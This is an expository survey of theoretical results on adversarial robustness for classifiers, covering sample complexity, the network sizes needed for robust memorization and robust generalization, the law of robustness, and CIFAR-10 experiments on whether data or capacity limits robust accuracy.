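Gaussian classes overlap, so no classifier is perfectly robust on them. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, ask whether robust learning still needs more examples than standard learning when a perfectly robust classifier exists. They require that some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius δ, which means that a hyperplane separates the two classes even when every point is replaced by the ball of radius δ around it.

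This is a stronger condition than ρ below 1. For example, suppose class +1 has one point at (0, 0.1) and class −1 has two points at (−1, −0.1) and (1, −0.1). The l-infinity distance between the classes is 1, so ε is 0.5. But every straight line that separates the classes comes within 0.1 of at least one point, so a linear classifier can be robust only at radii below 0.1, where ρ is less than 0.2.

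For clean learning, the important quantity is the aspect ratio k, the diameter of the data divided by the linear margin, both in Euclidean distance. A classical theorem states that the hyperplane separating a sample of n examples with the largest margin has an expected clean error of at most a constant times k²/n, a bound that does not involve the dimension.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that it does appear for robust error. For any δ, any k above 20, and every learning algorithm and sample size n, there is a distribution that meets their condition, has an aspect ratio of at most k, and gives an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n. This can only apply once n exceeds some multiple of d, since an error cannot be above 1. With k fixed, the clean error on the same distribution is of order 1/n, so the two errors differ by a factor of d.

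In the hard distributions, the classes touch the separating hyperplane from both sides once they are enlarged by the perturbation radius, so only that hyperplane is perfectly robust. To find it, the learner has to get the tilt right in every direction, which takes examples close to the edge of the classes. Clean accuracy is easier to achieve because any hyperplane through the gap between the original classes is enough, and the learner can find one from a sample that doesn't contain the points nearest the boundary.

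A rough count explains the d/n. Suppose the learner needs about d kinds of edge example to determine the tilt, and each kind has probability 1/n. A sample of n examples misses a given kind with probability about 0.37. The learner then has to guess, and each wrong guess adds about 1/n to the robust error, so the total is of order d/n.

The gap in the rates of Dan and colleagues comes from the difference between the least clean and the least robust error. Here both errors are zero, so this gap has a different source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also discuss an earlier result of Cullina and co-workers, in which the VC dimension of linear classifiers is d + 1 with or without an adversary. In the worst case, then, both kinds of learning need a number of examples proportional to d. But the worst case for clean learning may have a tiny margin. When the margin is large, only the robust learner needs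 more examples as the dimension grows.

If the hyperplane still separates the classes with a positive margin after they are enlarged by δ, a simple algorithm does better. It goes through the examples one at a time and finds the worst perturbation of each within δ. If the current classifier gets the perturbed input wrong, the algorithm adds that input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. Its expected robust error is at most a constant times K²/n, where K is the aspect ratio of the enlarged classes. As δ approaches the largest radius at which a hyperplane can still separate the enlarged classes, their margin goes to zero and K grows without limit.

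Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this bound independent of the dimension, but for l-infinity perturbations it can still grow with d. The enlarged classes contain l-infinity balls of radius δ, which have Euclidean diameter 2δ√d, so K² is at least 4δ²d divided by the square of the remaining margin. The dimension cancels if that margin also grows like √d, as it does when the classes differ by a fixed amount in every coordinate. If they differ in only a few coordinates, the bound grows in proportion to d.

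## A fixed training set: how network size grows with the radius

A robust learner needs enough examples and a network large enough to represent a robust classifier. In the simplest version of the size question, we ignore new inputs and ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs for zero robust training error on N points, which means correctly labelling the whole ball of radius δ around each point. Theorists call this robust memorization.

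At radius zero, a network needs about √N parameters to fit N training points. The lower bound comes from the VC dimension, and Kim and colleagues credit Vardi and co-workers (2021) with networks that reach it. This bound and those that follow omit constants, logarithmic factors, and the roughly d parameters that connect a network to its d inputs. All the lower bounds are worst-case results.

### One bump for each positive example

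Li and colleagues construct a robust network for any training set with 2ε-separated classes, provided that δ is below ε/2 and the data lie within distance 1 of the origin. The construction works for both the Euclidean and the l-infinity norm. For each positive example xᵢ, the network computes a "bump", a function that is close to 1 near the example and close to 0 far from it:

bumpᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + C·tᵏ), where t is the distance from x to xᵢ

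With suitable C and k, the bump is above 3/4 on the ball around xᵢ and below 1/(2N) on the ball around every negative example. Any point in a negative example's ball is at least 2ε − δ from xᵢ, which is more than 3δ. Raising to the power k turns this factor of 3 into 3ᵏ, which must reach about 16N. For 50,000 examples, k = 13 is enough.

The network adds up the bumps and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds 5/8. In the ball around a positive example, that example's own bump contributes more than 3/4. In the ball around a negative example, there are at most N bumps, each less than 1/(2N), so their sum is less than 1/2. The network therefore labels every ball correctly.

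A ReLU network can only approximate powers and reciprocals, but good approximations take few parameters. Most of the parameters are used to compute the distance t, which involves all d coordinates and takes about d parameters per bump, so the total is about Nd. Only positive examples get bumps, so treating the rarer class as positive saves parameters. With a 9 to 1 split, this takes about a tenth as many parameters as giving every example a bump.

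Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, which greatly affects the parameter count. The bumps sit side by side, so a layer can have about Nd units, and the weights between units of different bumps are zero. Counting the zeros, the full matrix between two such layers has about N²d² entries.

### Two training points that force many labels

Li and colleagues also prove that about √(Nd) parameters are necessary. Suppose that networks with P parameters can robustly fit every 2ε-separated training set of N points. By a theorem from Gao and co-workers (2019), the same networks can label some set of about Nd points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least of order Nd. Since it is also at most of order P², P must be at least of order √(Nd).

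The theorem does not specify how large the radius must be. It can't hold at every radius, because about √N parameters are enough at radius zero. Kim and colleagues worked out the range for Euclidean distance, and their proof also shows where the extra points come from.

Suppose the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) should get the labels +1, −1 and +1, and a network is trained on only two points, (1, −1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, 1, −1) with label −1. The training points are 2√3 apart, so ε = √3. Each of the other three points is √2 from the training point with its intended label. For example, (1, 0, 0) differs from (1, −1, 1) by 1 in two coordinates. If ρ is at least √(2/3), or about 0.816, the radius is at least √2, so a robust network has to give all three points their intended labels. For any other choice of labels, a different pair of training points has the same effect. Networks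 that can robustly fit every such pair can therefore label the three points in every possible way.

With k coordinates instead of three, ε is √k and the distance to the right training point is √(k − 1). One pair then forces the labels of k points whenever k is at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Placing N/2 pairs far apart forces kN/2 labels, so

P is at least of order √( N/(1 − ρ²) )

Because k cannot exceed d, the bound stops growing at √(Nd), which it reaches at ρ = √(1 − 1/d). For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is 0.9998, so the bound reaches √(Nd) only for training sets whose balls almost touch. At ρ = 0.9 the bound is only 2.3 times √N, and below about 0.7 each pair forces just one label, so the argument gives nothing beyond √N.

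### Upper bounds in the Euclidean norm

Kim and colleagues state their bounds in terms of ρ alone because rescaling the data does not change the network size. The following table is for Euclidean distance and N ≥ d, and its weight counts include zero weights.

| Ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice for every training set | Parameters that some training set requires |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | √N |
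| from there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with tiny errors | √N |
| from there to 1 | N·d²·ρ⁴ | ρ²d² + √(N/(1 − ρ²)), with the second term at most √(Nd) |

The upper bounds for adjacent ranges agree at the boundaries. They give about √N at the first boundary, N at the second and Nd² as ρ approaches 1. For N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the boundaries are at 0.00000007 and 0.0036, so the radius must be extremely small for robustness not to increase the required network size.

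All three constructions begin by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. A suitable projection from d to m dimensions shrinks the distances between training points to no less than about √(m/d) times their original length. The balls keep their radius, so they stay apart only if ρ is below roughly √(m/d), which requires m to be at least of order ρ²d. In the largest range of ρ, the network has layers of about this width. Two such layers have about ρ⁴d² weights between them, and the total is N times that.

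For smaller ratios, about log N dimensions are enough. Kim and colleagues then divide the projected space into a grid of small cubes, number the cubes, and use the √N method of Vardi and co-workers to memorize which label goes with which number. The cube number jumps at the edge of a cube, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it gets the number wrong in a thin band along each edge. Every ball therefore has to lie inside a cube and away from these bands.

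This explains the first boundary in the table. To keep the classes in different cubes, the side of a cube has to be about ε/√d. Shifting the whole grid can move the edges away from the balls, but in each direction every ball rules out a range of shifts about 2δ long. A shift that avoids all N balls is guaranteed only if 2Nδ is less than the side of a cube, which requires ρ to be below about 1/(N√d).

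In the middle range, no single shift works for all the balls, so the network handles the points in groups, each with its own shift. A group can contain about 1/(ρ√d) points, which makes about Nρ√d groups. Each group adds about the square root of its number of points to the network size, so the total is about N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2).

While the network memorizes one group, balls from other groups may cross the error bands. Thinner bands can make the affected fraction of each ball as small as desired, but not zero. An adversary could still choose points in the bands, so the middle bound doesn't guarantee a low robust training error. Kim and colleagues note that the same number of parameters gives exact robustness if some units may use a step function instead of a continuous one.

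For exact robustness with ReLU units alone, an older construction covers the middle range of ρ. According to Kim and colleagues, Egosi and co-workers showed in 2025 that a network of width about log N is enough for ρ below 1/√d. Kim and colleagues calculate that this network uses about N parameters. They also credit Yu and co-workers (2024) with an upper bound of about Nd² parameters for every ρ below 1. That bound matches Kim and colleagues' own near ρ = 1 but is much larger than theirs at smaller ρ.

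Li and colleagues suggested that their wide network, if its size was close to optimal, might explain why wider networks are easier to train robustly. The newer construction counts against this explanation because its width, about ρ²d, grows with N only through logarithms. The total sizes of the two constructions are hard to compare because N·d²·ρ⁴ includes zero weights and Nd does not. At ρ = 0.3 and d = 3,072, the first is about 25 times the second.

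### The width of the first layer

The term ρ²d² in the lower bound comes from a training set in which the origin has label −1 and the d standard basis vectors have label +1. Then ε = 1/2, and the radius is δ = ρ/2.

Suppose the first layer has m units. It multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows and adds constants. If W maps the difference between two inputs to zero, the first layer gives the same output for both, and so does every later layer. The vectors that W maps to zero form a subspace, called the null space, of at least d − m dimensions.

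A point in the ball around a unit vector and a point in the ball around the origin can differ by any vector within 2δ = ρ of that unit vector. The null space must therefore stay at least ρ away from every unit vector. But the average squared distance from the unit vectors to a subspace of d − m dimensions is m/d, so at least one unit vector lies within √(m/d) of it. Hence ρ is at most √(m/d), and

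m ≥ ρ²d

Each first-layer unit has d weights, so the first layer has at least ρ²d² weights in total. For training sets with fewer than d + 1 points, N − 1 replaces d in the width bound. Unlike the other lower bounds, this one has no unknown constant. At ρ = 0.3 and d = 3,072, the network needs at least 277 first-layer units and so about 850,000 weights.

Kim and colleagues' lower and upper bounds on the number of parameters agree for ρ up to 1/(5N√d). When N exceeds d, their bounds on the width also agree at every ratio ρ, up to logarithmic factors. For larger ρ, the number of parameters needed remains uncertain. Where ρ²d² is the larger part of the lower bound, the upper bound exceeds it by a factor of about Nρ², or 4,500 at ρ = 0.3 with 50,000 examples. It is not known whether every training set has a robust network much smaller than the upper bound or some training sets need one that large.

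### The l-infinity norm

For l-infinity perturbations, the width bound is stronger when ρ > 1/2. Kim and colleagues prove that some training sets then need a first layer of at least min(N − 1, d) units. They attribute an earlier version to Yu and co-workers, who assumed ρ ≥ 0.8 and N > d.

The proof uses the same training set, in which the origin has one label and the unit vectors have the other. Suppose W maps some nonzero vector z to zero. Scale z so that its largest coordinate, say the j-th, is 1. Half of z is then within l-infinity distance 1/2 of the j-th unit vector, because the j-th coordinates differ by 1/2 and the others by at most 1/2. If ρ is above 1/2, the first layer gives the same output for some point near the origin and some point near that unit vector. To rule this out, W must have a null space containing only the zero vector, and therefore at least d rows.

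In two dimensions, a first layer with one unit and weights 0.4 and −1 gives z = (1, 0.4). At ρ = 0.6 the radius is 0.3. The point (0.75, 0.1) is in the ball around (1, 0), and (0.25, −0.1) is in the ball around the origin. The weighted sum is 0.2 for both, so this network misclassifies one of them whatever its later layers compute.

At radius zero, one first-layer unit is enough, since the sum of the coordinates is 0 at the origin and 1 at every unit vector. An adversary with radius δ can change this sum by up to dδ, so the unit is robust only for δ below 1/(2d). The linear margin of this training set is much smaller than ε, so the network needs the extra units to be robust at radius ε.

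A first layer of d units is enough for this training set at every ratio below 1. The i-th unit computes xᵢ − 1/2 and replaces negative results with zero. Every unit outputs zero in the ball around the origin, while at least one output is positive in the ball around a unit vector. The first layer has d² weights, but only d of them are nonzero, so the quadratic growth in this example comes from including the zero weights in the count.

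For ρ up to 1/2, the l-infinity bound is the same as the Euclidean one, ρ² × min(N − 1, d). The bound is about 260 units and 800,000 weights for CIFAR-10, given its dimension and measured ratio of 0.29. The smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 6 million parameters, so this lower bound does not suggest that current networks are too small to fit the training images robustly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, networks fit them almost perfectly.

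The other Euclidean results carry over less well to the l-infinity norm. In the argument with two training points, the pair is 2 apart in this norm, so ε = 1, and each unit vector is 1 away from the training point with its label. The balls reach the unit vectors only at ρ = 1, so the argument gives no more than √N for ρ < 1. Li and colleagues also state their √(Nd) bound for the l-infinity norm, but they don't specify a range of radii.

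Kim and colleagues derive upper bounds for l-infinity perturbations by enclosing each l-infinity ball in a Euclidean ball whose radius is √d times as large. Every range in the table then shrinks by a factor of √d, and the last one ends at ρ = 1/√d instead of 1. For CIFAR-10 images, the bounds only cover ratios up to 0.018. The construction of Li and colleagues reaches a ratio of 1/2 in the l-infinity norm.

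### The law of robustness

A robust fit to the training set restricts a network only inside the balls, and the function can be very steep between them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) instead studied how smooth a network can be everywhere. Their "law of robustness" is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output changes. As Li and colleagues summarise it, a network with P parameters that fits N examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

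√( Nd/P )

The law applies when a network predicts noisy numerical values and fits them more closely than the true relationship does. The inputs must also come from an "isoperimetric" distribution, meaning that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Then the network needs about Nd parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant bounded as N and d grow. For the CIFAR-10 training set, Nd is 154 million. The √N networks of Kim and colleagues do not contradict the law, because nothing limits their steepness outside the balls.

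A small Lipschitz constant helps with robustness, but a large one shows only that the function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any likely input. As Li and colleagues point out, the law therefore does not by itself bound robust test error.

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic" open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to establish it for squared loss and Euclidean perturbations. If a function has clean training loss R̂ and Lipschitz constant L, then

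robust training loss ≤ (√R̂ + Lδ)²

The expected test loss, however, is at least the variance of the noise. A function that fits the noise closely and changes slowly therefore has a lower robust loss on the training set than on new data. Such a gap is likely only if functions with Lipschitz constant L can fit many arbitrary values, which gives a lower bound on L.

More and colleagues conclude that the bound on L over all functions has order N^(1/d), the same as in an earlier result for any distribution on a bounded region, without perturbations. For functions with small robust test loss, they find that the bound depends on δ. They suggest that the radius affects the bound only when one considers just the functions that training might reach.

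Their formulas do not support this contrast. They define "small" by an upper limit on the average squared loss value. No loss value exceeds 4, so a limit of 16 admits every function, and the formula still depends on δ at that limit. The dependence on δ therefore cannot come from restricting the functions. With the noise level and the dimension fixed, L must be at least of order N^(1/d) or 1/δ, whichever is smaller, under the formula. Once L reaches 1/δ, the output can change by a fixed amount within the perturbation radius, and the bound stops growing with N.

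The bound is also weak in high dimensions. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates, N^(1/d) is 1.004, so a larger training set hardly changes it. More and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not directly involve the number of parameters. It therefore cannot give the network size needed for low robust test error. Li and colleagues prove that this size can be exponential in d.

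## Points on a grid beside a hyperplane: when robustness needs an exponentially large network

A training set is finite, but robust test error depends on every input the distribution can produce, and the number of possible inputs can grow exponentially with the dimension d. Li and colleagues study how large a ReLU network must be to achieve low robust test error when the classes are 2ε-separated and every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Their theorems cover the Euclidean and l-infinity norms, and this section presents the l-infinity versions.

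### Separated classes with no other structure

For any two 2ε-separated classes and any radius δ below ε, some network with about

(1/(ε − δ))^d

parameters has zero robust error. This omits logarithmic factors and a constant multiplying ε − δ, which is also raised to the power d.

The network approximates a version of the distance-based classifier, (q − p)/(q + p), where p is the distance from a point to class +1 and q is its distance to class −1. This function equals 1 on class +1 and −1 on class −1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε. Li and colleagues show that a network is robust if its output is within 1 − ρ of this function everywhere, with ρ = δ/ε.

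Suppose an adversary moves an input of class +1 to a point where the network's output is negative. At that point, (q − p)/(q + p) is below 1 − ρ, so p/(p + q) is above ρ/2. Since p + q is at least 2ε, p is greater than ρε, which equals δ. The point is therefore too far from class +1 for the adversary to reach.

One can approximate a function this closely when it changes at a rate of up to 1/ε by dividing the cube into cells with sides of about (1 − ρ)ε = ε − δ and storing a value for each. The formula comes from the number of cells, which is 20²¹, or about 2 × 10²⁷, for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and d = 21.

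A network may need exponential size even without an adversary. Points whose coordinates are all multiples of 2ε are at least 2ε apart, so every labelling of them gives 2ε-separated classes. For ε = 0.1, each coordinate has six possible values, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁶ points in 21 dimensions. If networks with at most P parameters can classify all 2ε-separated classes with zero clean error, they can label these points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least the number of points. Since their VC dimension is also at most about P², P must be at least of order (1/(2ε))^(d/2), up to logarithmic factors.

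Both clean and robust classification are hard in this theorem's worst case, so it does not show that robustness is harder to achieve than clean accuracy. Li and colleagues note that networks often reach high clean accuracy in practice, and warn that real data may have structure the theorem does not account for. They therefore look for classes on which clean classification is easy but robust classification is still hard.

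### A grid shifted to both sides of a hyperplane

Their main theorem concerns classes that a hyperplane separates. For every radius δ below ε, it states that there are two such classes, also 2ε-separated, with the following property. If all inputs are equally likely, every ReLU network with fewer than about

(1/(2ε))^((d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust error of at least a fixed positive constant. The proof gives 1/10 for this constant. (Li and colleagues extend the theorem to distributions that are not too uneven.)

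To build the classes, let K = ⌊1/(2ε)⌋, which is 1/(2ε) rounded down to a whole number. Let each of the first d − 1 coordinates take the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. This gives K^(d−1) grid positions. Choose a label φ(g), either +1 or −1, for each position g, in any way at all. Each position then contributes a single input:

( g, 1/2 + δ·φ(g) ), with label φ(g)

The inputs of class +1 lie δ above the hyperplane where the last coordinate is 1/2, and those of class −1 lie δ below it.

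With d = 2 and ε = 0.1, K is 5 and the positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If their labels are +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1, and δ is 0.05, the inputs are (0.2, 0.55), (0.4, 0.45), (0.6, 0.55), (0.8, 0.55) and (1, 0.45).

Two inputs from different positions differ by at least 1/K in one of the first d − 1 coordinates, and 1/K is at least 2ε because K is at most 1/(2ε). Each position has inputs of only one class. Inputs of opposite classes are therefore at least 2ε apart, even though their last coordinates differ by only 2δ, which can be tiny.

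A classifier that compares the last coordinate with 1/2 has zero clean error. Li and colleagues prove that, whenever a hyperplane separates the classes, an efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier with clean error at most β using on the order of d/β² examples.

### Why small networks fail

The last coordinate reveals the label, but an adversary with radius δ can set it to 1/2 for every input. The ball around the input from position g contains the point (g, 1/2), so a classifier that is robust at this input must give (g, 1/2) the label φ(g). In the two-dimensional example, a network that is robust on all five inputs has to determine the label from the grid position alone, with output +1 at (0.2, 0.5), −1 at (0.4, 0.5), and so on.

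There are G = K^(d−1) positions. If networks of a given size can reach zero robust error for every choice of labels, they can label the G points on the hyperplane in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least G.

A network with a robust error of up to 1/10 may misclassify some of the points on the hyperplane, so Li and colleagues use a counting argument. Suppose that, for every labelling φ, some network of the given size has a robust error of at most 1/10.

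1. Each such network labels at least 0.9G of the points on the hyperplane correctly. Consider sets of V = G/2 points. The number of these sets on which the network makes no mistake is at least the number of ways to choose V points from 0.9G.
2. There are 2^G labellings. The same V points with the same labels can come up for at most 2^(G−V) of them, because only the labels of the other points can vary.
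3. Dividing by the number of ways to choose V points from G shows that some set of V points receives at least 1.6^V different labellings from the networks.
4. By a standard lemma, a family with VC dimension D can give V points at most (eV/D)^D labellings, where e is about 2.718. If D were V/10, this would be about 1.39^V, which is too few.

The VC dimension must therefore be at least V/10, or K^(d−1)/20.

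The known upper bounds on VC dimension apply to networks with one fixed arrangement of units and connections, but different labellings may require different arrangements. Li and colleagues therefore embed every network with at most M parameters in one larger network with at most M³ parameters. The larger network's VC dimension is at most about (M³)² = M⁶, so M⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1), and M at least of order K^((d−1)/6).

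The embedding makes the bound much weaker than it needs to be. There are at most about (M + d)^(2M) ways to arrange M connections, so allowing every arrangement adds only about M log(M + d) to the VC dimension. Without the embedding, the bound improves to K^((d−1)/2), up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues omit the embedding in their theorem on clean classification. For networks of a fixed depth, the VC dimension grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, so the bound is close to K^(d−1).

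The proof uses only one property of ReLU networks, the upper bound on their VC dimension. Li and colleagues therefore extend the result to every family of models whose VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the number of parameters. This includes networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial activations. The exponent depends on the polynomial, but the required size is still exponential in d. The extension does not cover a classifier that outputs the sign of sin(wx), which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

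A more direct count shows that almost every labelling is hard. A family with VC dimension G/20 can label the points on the hyperplane in at most about 2^(0.29G) ways. Each of these labellings agrees with at most 2^(0.47G) labellings on at least 90% of the points. The family can therefore reach a robust error of 1/10 on at most 2^(0.76G) of the 2^G labellings, a fraction of 2^(−0.24G). On a large grid, labels chosen by coin toss are almost certain to be hard.

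Smaller networks do even worse. If the VC dimension is a thousandth of G, then by the same counting argument the robust error is at least 43% for almost every labelling, so the network does not do much better than a constant classifier.

### The bound for 21 and for 3,072 coordinates

The table gives the bound for a small example and for the dimension and separation of CIFAR-10. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured give ε = 0.106 for CIFAR-10.

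| Quantity | ε = 0.1, d = 21 | ε = 0.106, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 4 |
| Grid positions, K^(d−1) | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁸⁴⁸ |
| VC dimension needed, K^(d−1)/20 | 4.8 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁸⁴⁷ |
| Size bound of Li and colleagues, K^((d−1)/6) | 214 | 10³⁰⁸ |
| Size bound without the embedding, K^((d−1)/2) | 9.8 million | 3 × 10⁹²⁴ |

Both size bounds omit an unknown constant and logarithmic factors. With 21 coordinates, the bound of Li and colleagues therefore rules out almost no networks, although the grid has 95 trillion positions. With 3,072 coordinates, the constant hardly matters because the bound is about 10³⁰⁸, while the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 all had fewer than a billion parameters.

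The second column uses only CIFAR-10's dimension and its smallest distance between classes. It applies to the hardest data with those two properties, and the actual CIFAR-10 photographs may be far easier.

For MNIST, where the smallest distance is 0.737, K is 1. The grid then has a single position, so the construction gives no bound. Allowing the coordinate value 0 as well would solve this, because 0 and 1 are more than 0.737 apart. Each of the first 783 coordinates would have two possible values, giving 2⁷⁸³ positions.

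An exponentially large network is also enough for the grid. The grid has K^(d−1) inputs, so for δ below ε/2 the construction with one bump per positive example needs at most about d·K^(d−1) parameters. This bound grows with the number of examples, so a training set of 50,000 inputs from the 21-dimensional grid needs only about a million parameters. Li and colleagues describe an "exponential separation" between the network sizes needed for low robust training error and for low robust test error, which on the grid correspond to fitting a small sample and fitting every position.

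### One data set at different radii

As Li and colleagues say in their introduction, the lower bound holds for an arbitrarily small perturbation radius. However, the data set depends on the radius, and the construction places the inputs closer to the hyperplane when the radius is smaller. The theorem does not provide a single data set that is hard at every radius, and no data set with a positive linear margin can be hard at every radius.

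We can see how the difficulty depends on the radius for fixed data by placing the inputs at a distance s from the hyperplane that does not depend on δ. In this example, ε = 0.1, d = 21 and s = 0.01, and coin tosses determine the labels.

If δ is below 0.01, no perturbation reaches the hyperplane. The classifier that compares the last coordinate with 1/2 then has zero robust error with only two parameters, a weight and a constant.

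When δ is at least 0.01, an adversary can move every input onto the hyperplane. The proof uses no other property of the radius, so the same labels remain hard for every δ from 0.01 to 0.1. A perfectly robust classifier still exists in this range, since the nearest-class rule works, but small networks cannot represent it.

At δ = 0.1, inputs from neighbouring positions with opposite labels conflict. In a block of positions that differ by at most one step in each coordinate, all inputs are within 0.2 of one another. Coin tosses decide the labels, so a large block has almost equal numbers of each, and nearly every input can be paired with one of the other class. The lowest possible robust error therefore rises from zero to almost one half, and a larger network cannot reduce it.

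| Radius δ | Ratio ρ | Least robust error of any classifier | Robust error when comparing the last coordinate with 1/2 | Size needed for robust error of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | below 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 parameters |
| 0.01 to just below 0.1 | 0.1 to just below 1 | 0 | 1 (about 1/2 at exactly 0.01) | exponential in d |
| 0.1 and above | 1 and above | almost 1/2 | 1 | no size is enough |

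The linear margin determines where the exponential range begins, and half the separation determines where it ends. The robustness ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether a small robust network exists. If s were 0.0001, the exponential range would begin at a ratio of 0.001.

Tilting the hyperplane cannot increase its margin when three consecutive positions along a line have the labels +1, −1 and +1. The midpoint of the two outer inputs lies exactly 2s above the middle input. A separating hyperplane must pass between these two points, so its margin is at most s. With coin-toss labels, such triples occur throughout the grid.

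At δ = s, where Li and colleagues place their inputs, the result depends on whether a ball includes its surface. Their definition includes it, so one face of every ball lies in the hyperplane. A classifier that only compares the last coordinate with 1/2 gives every point of the hyperplane the same label, so it makes a robust error on every input of the other class. If the balls did not include their surface, they would not reach the hyperplane, and the same classifier would be perfectly robust. Placing the inputs slightly closer than δ to the hyperplane removes this dependence, and Li and colleagues use an arbitrarily small shift in their proof sketch.

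### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

The simple classifier can classify most inputs correctly under random noise even when an adversary can make it misclassify all of them. If the inputs lie 0.009 from the hyperplane, an adversary who can change the last coordinate by up to 0.01 can move every input across, but uniform random noise over the same range moves only 5% of them across.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), gave theoretical examples with the same contrast. In each, a simple classifier is accurate even under random l-infinity noise, but every simple classifier has a high robust error. Robust classifiers exist but are more complex, exponentially so in some examples. The paper suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may come from the structure of current classifiers. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues,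 the trade-off instead comes from the distribution and affects every classifier.

Li and colleagues say that this earlier work did not account for the separation of real data. Their grid shows that the difficulty remains with separated data, even when a hyperplane also divides the classes.

### Labels with and without a pattern

The proof shows that hard labellings exist, and the direct count shows that most labellings are hard, but neither identifies a specific hard labelling. Labellings with a short description can be easy.

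Suppose, in the 21-dimensional example, that a position has the label +1 when its first coordinate is above 0.5. A classifier that compares the first coordinate with 0.5 is then perfectly robust at every radius below 0.1, and it needs two parameters. The grid, the separation and the distance from the hyperplane where the last coordinate is 1/2 are unchanged.

A labelling can also be easy when the labels change at every step. Number the values of each coordinate from 1 to 5 and give a position the label +1 if its numbers add up to an even total, as on a chessboard. A network can compute this label in three stages:

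1. For each of the first 20 coordinates, a staircase function turns every value in the ball around a grid value into that value's number.
2. A single unit adds up the 20 numbers.
3. A zigzag function is positive at even totals and negative at odd ones.

Each staircase needs 8 ReLU units and the zigzag about 80, for a total of about 700 nonzero parameters. The network is perfectly robust at every radius below 0.1, on all 95 trillion positions. A complicated decision boundary therefore requires a large network only if it lacks any pattern that a small network can use. This condition qualifies the statement by Li and colleagues that their proof "formalizes the folklore" that adversarial training is hard because it needs a more complicated boundary.

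The labels of photographs do have patterns of this kind. The best networks classify about 74% of CIFAR-10 test images robustly, compared with 10% for guessing. If coin tosses set the labels on a grid of the same dimension and separation, networks of that size could hardly do better than a constant classifier. CIFAR-10 is therefore much easier than the worst case, but this comparison does not show how large a network must be to classify the remaining images robustly.

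The measured separation can't distinguish between the two situations, since CIFAR-10's training images stay separated even with random labels.

### Network size or training data

Li and colleagues conjecture that current networks have low robust test accuracy because of limited expressive power (the range of functions a network of practical size can represent), not because of limitations in the training algorithms. As evidence, they note that practitioners commonly use larger networks for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues instead blame the training methods.

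Network size and training may also interact. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained to minimise its training error fits simple features first and ignores complex robust ones. It proves that robust accuracy may be low when perturbed data is harder to fit than the original data. On the grid, the last coordinate is a simple feature that ordinary training can fit.

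We can't use the grid to decide between these explanations, because a learner would fail on it even with a network of unlimited size. Each label is a coin toss, so the training labels give no information about the label of any other position. After 50,000 examples from the 21-dimensional grid, a learner has seen fewer than one position in a billion. If the adversary moves every input to the hyperplane, the learner has to guess almost every label, so its expected robust error is practically one half. The theorem on network size concerns a separate obstacle, which would remain even if the learner had all the labels.

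Prach and Lampert (2024) used nearly the same construction in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* to prove a lower bound on the amount of training data needed for robust classification. The first d − 1 coordinates of each point are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary function of them determines the label. One extra, tiny coordinate also reveals the label. For n training examples, they set d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. Every learning algorithm then has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all labellings, even though a linear classifier has perfect clean accuracy and a perfectly robust classifier exists.

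For 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are 2²² (about 4.2 million) possible inputs. A network of ordinary size could store a label for each of them, but the learner has no way to find out most of the labels, so in this example lack of data becomes a problem long before network size does.

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed for l-infinity perturbations. If some classifier is perfectly robust at radius r, then the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy, on average, at radius r/2 with 37 × ⌈1/r⌉^d examples, where ⌈1/r⌉ is 1/r rounded up. So exponentially many examples are always enough in this setting, as are exponentially many parameters.

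Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that data is the limiting factor. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For such a network, a large enough gap between the top two class scores proves that the prediction is robust at that input. One network reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training set, even for perturbations of Euclidean length 1, but did much worse on the test set. They conclude that capacity is "not the current bottleneck".

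Prach and Lampert add that a network able to fit the available training images may still be too small to fit the whole distribution. Li and colleagues expect the same, because they prove that robustly fitting a training set takes far fewer parameters than robustly fitting the distribution. Yang and colleagues obtained near-perfect robust accuracy by training on the test set, but that set is also a finite list of images, so their result does not show that the same network could fit the whole distribution.

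Prach and Lampert found that doubling the number of training images, with the same amount of computation, reliably raised certified robust accuracy on test images by about 5% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less. They expect larger networks to become useful once the training set is larger by a few orders of magnitude.

Prach and Lampert also looked for the equivalent of the grid's last coordinate in CIFAR-10. They used principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remained still had a test accuracy of about 85%. The last 1,024 components contain 0.02% of the variance. Using only these gave 39% clean test accuracy, but the images vary too little along them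 to allow any robust classification, even of the training images.

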